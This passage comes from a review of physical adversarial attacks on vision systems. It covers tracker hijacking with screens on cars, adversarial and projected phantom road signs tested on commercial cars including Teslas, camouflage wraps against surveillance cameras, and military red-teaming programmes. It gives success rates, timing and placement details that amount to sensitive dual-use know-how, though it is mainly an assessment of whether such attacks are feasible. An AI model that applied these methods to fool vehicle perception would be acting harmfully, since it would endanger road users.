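In Jia and colleagues' digital tests on 20 video clips, hijacking took two to three frames on average. But Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *ControlLoc* that those tests relied on false boxes placed by hand. When they computed patches by the method in Jia and colleagues' appendix, the attack succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and no physical tests.

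ControlLoc first searches for the best place for the patch on the back of the vehicle, then optimises the pattern there. It creates the false box before adjusting the box's position and shape, because the two goals interfered when pursued together. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, but the only thing they need to know about the tracker is how much overlap it requires for a match.

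Across four detectors, four trackers and two sets of driving videos, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and took an average of 2.8 frames. In a separate comparison, patches placed at the computed position on the vehicle succeeded 85% of the time, and patches in random positions only 20%. Ma and colleagues say the position needs to be only approximately right, not accurate to the pixel.

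For the physical trials, the researchers put a 32-inch monitor on the back of a real car, because the pattern has to change and a paper patch can't. The monitor played an ordinary advertisement with one frame that moved the detector's bounding box and three that hid the car from the detector. The researchers drove towards the car along four lines about a metre apart, against six backgrounds and in three kinds of light, and recorded five videos of each combination. The detector and tracker came from Apollo.

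| Light | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sunny, about 20,000 lux | 77% |
| Cloudy, about 8,000 lux | 87% |
| Night, about 70 lux | 73% |

The average over all 360 videos was 79%. Sunlight made the screen look dimmer and darkness caused glare, but neither came close to stopping the attack. A projected pattern, by contrast, can fail at a few hundred lux. The line of approach mattered about as much as the light. The two lines used to move the car out of the lane gave 61% and 80%, and the two used to move it in gave 88% and 86%.

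The patch has to work only briefly, unlike a pattern that hides a stop sign, which must work throughout the car's approach. The attacker instead needs good timing, since the four frames must appear while the other car is in range.

In these trials, an attack succeeded if the tracker lost the car in a recorded video. To find out how a vehicle would respond, the team fed the measured movements of the box into Apollo in a simulator. The abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and needless emergency stops in 96.3%, an average of 84.4%. The results section gives 72.1% and 82.9%, an average of 77.5%. An earlier version, *ControlLoc* (2024), gives 77.5% as the success rate in the real-vehicle tests. The simulated attack was least effective at low speeds, partly because the effect could wear off before the car reached the obstacle.

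When Apollo fused camera and lidar data, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time if the camera was the main sensor, but the system often corrected the error if lidar was. Ma and colleagues didn't test any commercial driving systems, and they cite evidence that attacks from academic research generally have little effect on such systems.

### Altered signs and four commercial cars

That evidence comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such results apply to other cars.

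They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The team does not say which model was left out or which result belongs to which car. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both.

The team tested RP₂, FTE and SIB (a method from 2019), the three attacks that physical tests had already shown could hide signs from models other than the ones they were computed on. They computed one version of each attack on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN, then tested both against all five sign-reading functions, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away, on the roof of a car park in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded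 if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, RP₂ computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, succeeded in all three. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. FTE, which had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, failed against all four cars.

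Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination, since an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 71%. The low speed also helped the cars, because their sign-reading software had far more frames than usual in which to detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The overall result is still strong evidence that success against an academic model doesn't predict success against a production car.

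### What happens when a car remembers signs

Wang and colleagues then tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, and cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing its position. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than 3 seconds.

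With this kind of memory, a hiding attack fails if the car detects the sign even once for long enough to store it. Wang and colleagues express this as

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

where SysHA is the chance of hiding a real sign for the whole approach and SysAA is the chance of making the car store a false one. The distance *d* over which the detector can normally see the sign is divided into *n* equal parts, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the attack's success rate in part *i*. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the time it needs to store a sign. If an approach contains five chances to store a sign and the attack works half the time at each, it hides a real sign in 3% of approaches but creates a false one in 97%.

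Applied to printed signs filmed outdoors, with full knowledge of the detector, the formula gives much lower success rates than the average per frame.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB's attack for creating a false sign reached 87.6% by the same reckoning, and 64.2% against models it wasn't computed for.

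These percentages depend heavily on *t*, which the team knows only to be one second or less. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time over 30 m, and the car is doing 25 mph. The attack hides the sign in 75% of approaches if the car needs a full second to store it, but in less than 1% if one frame at 20 frames per second is enough. The published results average over the range of possible values of *t*. The formula also treats each part of the approach as independent.

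Sign memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Maps don't explain the failures either, because the signs stood on a car park roof, where no map would show them. The patterns may not have suited the commercial models.

### Phantoms and a Mobileye camera

If memory makes false signs easier to create, an attacker may not need a computed pattern. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested this in *MobilBye* by projecting pictures of speed limit signs. Their target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device for existing cars with a windscreen camera and a small display. It warns the driver but can't steer or brake.

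They stood a projector about 2.5 m from a white screen and drove a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h.

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size | No detection below 16 cm across; larger signs detected from about 5 to 16 m |
| Duration | 100 milliseconds was enough; shorter projections failed |
| Time of day | Some success at every hour, most in the evening and at night |
| Colour | Every colour scheme worked, including black and white |
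| Shape | None of seven incorrect shapes worked |

The light test used 20 drives for each hour of the day. It recorded the hour but not the illuminance, so its results are not directly comparable with the lux figures in other trials. Nassi and colleagues say a better projector might raise the success rate.

They also projected 21 speed limits they describe as not used on real roads. According to their table, the device ignored 15 and displayed a speed for the other six, reading 88 as 80 and 180 as 110, for example. They conclude that incorrect limits are effective at misleading the device, but most had no effect.

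Finally, they used a projector on a drone to show the device a sign while the car drove through a city. The device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. This single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, and the error affected only the display.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the work to a car that could act on what it detected. They tested the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. All three systems treated briefly displayed flat images as real objects. In one demonstration, a stop sign shown for half a second in the corner of an advertisement on a digital screen made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. The Tesla mistook a flat projected image for a real object even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors.

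The shortest effective phantoms lasted 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye, according to a summary of press coverage in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). At 30 frames per second, these times would be about 13 and 4 frames, the same order of magnitude as the three to six detections that the published trackers need to start following an object. Neither company's settings are public.

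### Why a picture needs less exact alignment

A computed pattern relies on particular colours reaching particular parts of the detector's input, while a phantom relies on the detector's learned ability to recognise people and signs wherever they appear. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes phantoms as exploiting a model's "intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". Training a detector on more sizes, positions and lighting conditions makes it better at finding real signs, and probably projected ones too.

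A phantom also doesn't have to line up with anything. If the projector in the Mobileye test had pointed 5° to one side, the sign would have appeared 22 cm to that side on the same blank screen. The same error from the same distance would shift one of Lovisotto and colleagues' stop-sign patterns by nine cells.

A projected image must still meet some conditions. The Mobileye device rejected signs of the wrong shape, and a projector 30° to the side stretches a circle by 15%, but nobody has published a measurement of how much distortion the device accepts. The image must also be bright enough, face the camera and appear where the software will treat it as real. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows that an attacker with access to an advertiser's files can avoid aiming a projector by hiding phantom road signs in printed advertisements.

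These results are weak evidence about cars now on sale. The Mobileye tests used an add-on device from 2019 or earlier, and the Tesla tests used computers and software from 2020 or earlier. The sensors may also differ, since the Model X in those tests had radar, whereas Ma and colleagues describe Tesla's system in 2025 as relying mainly on cameras. Newer software may reject flat pictures more reliably, or the loss of radar may make them harder to reject. Wang and colleagues' commercial test doesn't settle this, because it tried only to hide signs, not to create fake ones.

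### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, showed a Toyota Yaris wrapped in a computed pattern at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that such patterns can stop surveillance cameras, such as Flock's licence plate readers, from detecting vehicles. Swearingen's project, noRecognition, generates the patterns by reinforcement learning, trying many patterns and favouring the changes that score well. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says that the car fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration.

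Cluley puts the number of tests at 31 million over the past year, or about one per second. Nearly all of them must therefore have been automated, most likely on digital images. They could show that the patterns fool particular models in software, but not how often a wrapped car goes undetected by a camera on a pole.

Jalopnik says Swearingen's own material gives little detail on how and why the patterns work. It is unclear which detectors and cameras he tested, at what distances, and whether they included a deployed Flock camera running Flock's own software. The demonstration is therefore evidence only that the wrap fooled some camera system under some conditions. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the wrap would also fool a commercial product.

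A fixed roadside camera is easier to attack in one respect, because it films each passing car from a similar height and a limited range of angles. A pattern on the car therefore has to work from fewer views than one on a stop sign. But the car appears in many frames, and one clear frame may be enough for the camera to record it. If the camera switches to infrared at night, the printed colours may also lose the contrast that the pattern depends on.

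Even if a system fails to detect a car, it could still read the license plate if it looks for plates directly. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attack the plate reader itself with a patterned frame around the plate. They name their target, the open-source program fast-alpr, and state that the attacker knows its inner workings. Other researchers can therefore check the claim, but this paper too leaves open whether the attack would work on Flock's software.

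## Assessments of whether anyone would use these attacks

A pattern that fools a camera is useful only to someone who wants that result and has no easier way to get it. The RAND report on the desert drone trial is mainly about whether anyone is in that position. Zhang and colleagues imagine US forces in the near future searching for one valuable enemy target with cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept communications. People can look at only a small part of the data, so AI goes through it first. People then check whatever the AI reports, which is why the enemy wants it to report nothing.

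### RAND's argument

Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that alter images inside the American network, partly because an enemy who got that far could launch more destructive attacks. The remaining option is to change the target itself, with paint, stickers or other alterations, which the enemy must design without controlling the camera's angle or distance.

RAND filmed its Jeep from at most about 0.4 km away. The report compares this with an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from 250 km. From there, even ignoring the curvature of the Earth, the camera's line of sight slopes down by only 1.7°, so a pattern painted on a roof or a field appears squashed to 3% of its length. A flat patch 48 m long would look about 1.5 m high. The report says an attacker might have to make patches as large as football fields, but at that angle even those wouldn't be enough. An upright panel would avoid the squashing,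 but it would face only one way.

A patch that large suits only stationary targets, and it may not work for long, because defenders who notice the pattern can retrain their model on it. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by adding simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images. The reflectors cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Noticing the attack is harder than retraining, because when the AI misses a target, people have nothing to check.

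The report's argument also relies on the car's other sensors, because a printed pattern does not affect radar. But several sensors can fail together, as the report's example shows. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, lidar and radar killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although nobody had attacked it. Its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the impact, discarding her earlier movements each time.

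RAND's final argument is that ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. It tested this only on sound, not on cameras. A system for identifying speakers was right 82% of the time on average. Computed noise lowered this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison puts the computed noise at a disadvantage, because it was designed to fool a system that transcribes speech, not one that identifies speakers. A tarpaulin probably costs less than a computed patch, and it also hides a vehicle from people, but RAND didn't measure either.

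The report covers only attempts to hide objects and leaves decoys for later work, so its conclusion doesn't apply to phantoms or to posters that cause false vehicle detections.

### How much an attacker has to know

RAND also argues that attackers need a lot of knowledge about the system, but its own experiment suggests otherwise. The team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. They then attacked the classifier, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker without the model trained a substitute and computed the attack on that.

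| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained model | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The classifier was right 73% of the time without an attack, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. An attacker who knew nothing lowered its accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for an attacker with full knowledge. Zhang and colleagues concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage. One defence backfired because splitting the training data among three models, so that two could be kept in reserve, produced weaker models. They were only 10% to 12% accurate under the attack that left the single model 18% accurate.

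These results are weak evidence about patches, because the attacker changed every pixel digitally, which is impossible from outside the camera, and the target was a classifier instead of a detector. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the substitute models were unusually similar to the target model because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike.

Physical tests support RAND's claim better than RAND's own experiment does. Nearly all the printed attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed, and stop-sign projections computed for one detector often failed against other detectors.

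### Rebuilding a published attack

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested feasibility by trying to repeat an attack. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) proposed two criteria. Reproducibility is whether someone can rebuild the attack from the published paper and code. Applicability is whether the attack still works once the pattern has been printed, attached by hand and filmed in uncontrolled conditions.

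They used GRAPHITE, a method for computing patches that make a classifier misread traffic signs, as their case study. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. To rebuild the method, they had to fix faults in the published code and find settings the paper didn't mention. They measured robustness as the share of simulated views in which the patch produces the intended wrong label.

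| Digital test | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Figure published with the method | 77.5% |
| Rebuilt version, same kinds of simulated view | 75.4% |
| Rebuilt version, different kinds of simulated view | 55.0% |

The method was therefore reproducible, with effort, but its published success depended partly on the choice of views. In a further digital test, changing only the perspective cut robustness from 70% to 23%, and brightening the picture instead cut it to 35%. Combining five changes cut it to between 7% and 18%. These were a 5° rotation of the patch, a shift in its hue, and changes to the perspective, brightness and colour saturation of the whole picture.

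They also printed patches on A4 paper and stuck them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked, while lighting mattered less. They report no success rates for these tests.

Hamon and Junklewitz could not find a reliable way to produce robust patches, despite knowing both AI and security, and they conclude that an attack on a real road would take considerable resources. Their experience is a useful check on published success rates, but it reflects the work of two people with limited time, using one attack and one small classifier. Some of the obstacles, such as faulty code, disappear once someone shares a fix. Sensitivity to perspective is harder to overcome because a car's view of the sign changes as it approaches.

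They add that their estimate would change if attackers broke into the servers that supply software to a whole fleet. Such attackers could alter images digitally in many cars at once without having to aim anything.

### What attack papers assume

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers judge attacks less strictly than defences. They counted 21 papers proposing attacks of this general kind and four proposing defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They cite a 2018 study of altered stop signs, part of the early work that Eykholt also led, as an example of an attack that assumes unusually privileged access.

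They suggest asking three questions about any attack. What does the attacker need beforehand? If the attacker has it, does the system already have a bigger security problem, such as leaked data or weak passwords? And do ordinary security measures already deal with that problem?

Their main example is an attack from a 2023 paper, in which a doctor or nurse could look at a patient's records improperly without alerting the hospital's model for detecting unusual access. In one version, the attacker has to know 30% of a week's access records, or nearly 25,000 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140. Someone who could get the rest would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the model altogether.

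Attacks on cameras often don't require a security failure, because anyone can stand beside a road, and an attacker can buy or rent the same car or drone and test patterns on it in private. Eykholt and colleagues show that a simple monitor can catch people who send many similar test images to an online service. In their trials, one such monitor stopped between 59% and 93% of attacks. A manufacturer would find it much harder to monitor someone who points a camera at a printed sign in a garage.

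The criticism is stronger against attacks that need full knowledge of the detector. Owning a car doesn't give someone a readable copy of its model, and attackers who had such a copy achieved many of the highest success rates for patches and projections.

### Knocking over the sign

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at any distance or angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing ones. If a car can use a map to stop where a sign has fallen, it can do the same where a patch hides the sign.

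The paper is mainly about defences against changes too small for people to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with such changes and found no convincing example. To get past a face recognition camera with guards nearby, for example, a good disguise would be better than patterned glasses because it would also fool the guards. Most patches and projections are easy to see, so the criticism of invisible changes doesn't apply to them, though the comparison with a bag still does.

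Sabotage also has drawbacks. Human drivers cannot see the sign either, so someone is likely to report it. A patch leaves the sign readable, so it may stay up longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. Covering a sign with a bag also cannot create a sign where there is none or make the car ahead seem to change lanes.

There may be a simple alternative even for those other aims. A flat picture of a car on the road fooled one detector almost as often as a computed poster did. Computing the pattern made a much bigger difference for the umbrella that draws in drones, at least when the person and place were unfamiliar.

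### Switching off, trying again and spending less

One reply to these criticisms is that an attacker can switch a projection on for one car and leave nothing behind, which isn't possible with a bag. The measurements support the claim that a projection can be brief fairly well, since a phantom shown for less than half a second was enough to affect a Tesla. They give less support to the claim that it can target a single car. A pattern projected onto a sign reaches every camera that can see the sign, so it singles out a car only when no other car is near. Light aimed into a lens does select one car, but it is much harder to aim, as Liu and colleagues found with their laser.

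Another reply is that a defence must work every time, while an attacker needs only one success. Eykholt and colleagues reject this as an excuse for unrealistic attacks, but whether it holds for patches depends on the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues calculated that the printed stop-sign attack RP₂ had a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign throughout a car's approach. If every car were an independent trial, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% with the eleventh car. A printed patch can be tried on each passing car without further effort from the attacker, while someone with a projector risks being seen each time.

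But repeated attempts probably aren't independent. On the four commercial cars, every combination of attack and car either failed in all three runs or worked in all three. A patch that fails against one model of car may well fail every time that model passes. Hiding a sign once also causes a crash only if something is in the car's way. Repeated attempts are more useful for false signs, which a car with sign memory has to accept only once, than against a number plate reader, which needs only one good frame to read the plate.

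Projectors may become cheaper, which would put attacks at dusk within more people's reach. By the earlier formula for illuminance, doubling a projector's range with the same lens takes four times the output. If price rises in proportion to output, prices would have to fall by three quarters for the same money to buy twice the range. Cheaper projectors wouldn't make aiming easier, and at twice the range the permitted pointing error would halve. For printed patches, cost is already hardly an obstacle.

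### Attacks on record

Eykholt and colleagues also describe four attacks outside the laboratory, taken from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. None involved a printed patch or a projection. In three, security researchers found exposed passwords and code at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, copied the behaviour of an email filter, and attacked their own company's malware detector. The fourth was a crime in 2018, when two fraudsters in China fooled a facial recognition system used for tax. They used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the system faked moving faces, so they did not need to aim anything.

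The paper also cites a study of a working phishing-page detector. The study found a few inputs designed to evade the detector, but their makers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling instead of any published method.

These examples can't establish that nobody has used a patch or a projection on a road or against a surveillance camera. ATLAS is a collection of selected cases, and none of these assessments included a search of crash investigations or police records for such attacks. Even a thorough search could miss some, because a successful hiding attack triggers no alarm, a projector leaves no mark, and an investigator may blame a missed sign on ordinary error. If investigators recognised one attack in twenty, there would be about a 60% chance that they would recognise none out of ten. Frequent use of conspicuous patterns would be much harder to overlook, so a lack of reports is better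 evidence against widespread use than against rare use. The patterned Toyota of 2026 was a public demonstration by a security specialist, not malicious use.

Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that Russian forces in the war in Ukraine were painting military vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War and may not be a computed pattern. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that they make a vehicle look unlike the pictures the AI was trained on. He expects any one design to work only briefly, which fits RAND's point about retraining. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, notes that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the important decisions.

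Neither article establishes how many drones the stripes have fooled, if any. The paint does show that an army thought the method worth trying. Painting stripes is also the kind of crude method that Gilmer and colleagues expected, since it requires no aiming and no access to the drone's software.

### SABER

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has set up a programme to test attacks on military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that most demonstrations were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's assessment is more cautious than RAND's conclusion that hiding attacks pose less risk than academic research implies.

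SABER has a red team that plays the enemy by attacking working military systems. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with driverless ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a short period for writing up. Bastian (2025), the programme manager, says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the ground vehicles follow predictable paths, while an attack on a drone may have to work from any direction. But the ground vehicles also carry lidar, radar and thermal sensors, whose readings could conflict with those of a fooled camera, while the drones have a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor.

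The programme scores the red team on cost as well as damage:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

Here *B* is the system's performance without an attack and *N* is its performance under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 5 km/h, so *P* is 0.25, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. With equal weights, the score is 2.4. Halving the cost raises it to 3.0, as would stopping the vehicle completely at the original cost. Few academic papers on patches or projections count the attacker's time and money in this way.

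For drones, Bastian lists the rate of failed missions as the measure under attack. This formula would then give a more damaging attack a lower score, so he presumably means the rate of successful missions.

Readers might not learn much about patches from a high score, because the red team can combine physical patterns with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the software environment in which a model runs also counts. To judge printed or projected patterns, readers would need separate results for each type of attack.

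DARPA's public material so far describes the plan but gives no results. DARPA awarded a contract to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE award, the ground-vehicle exercises should end around March 2027 and the drone exercises around December 2027.
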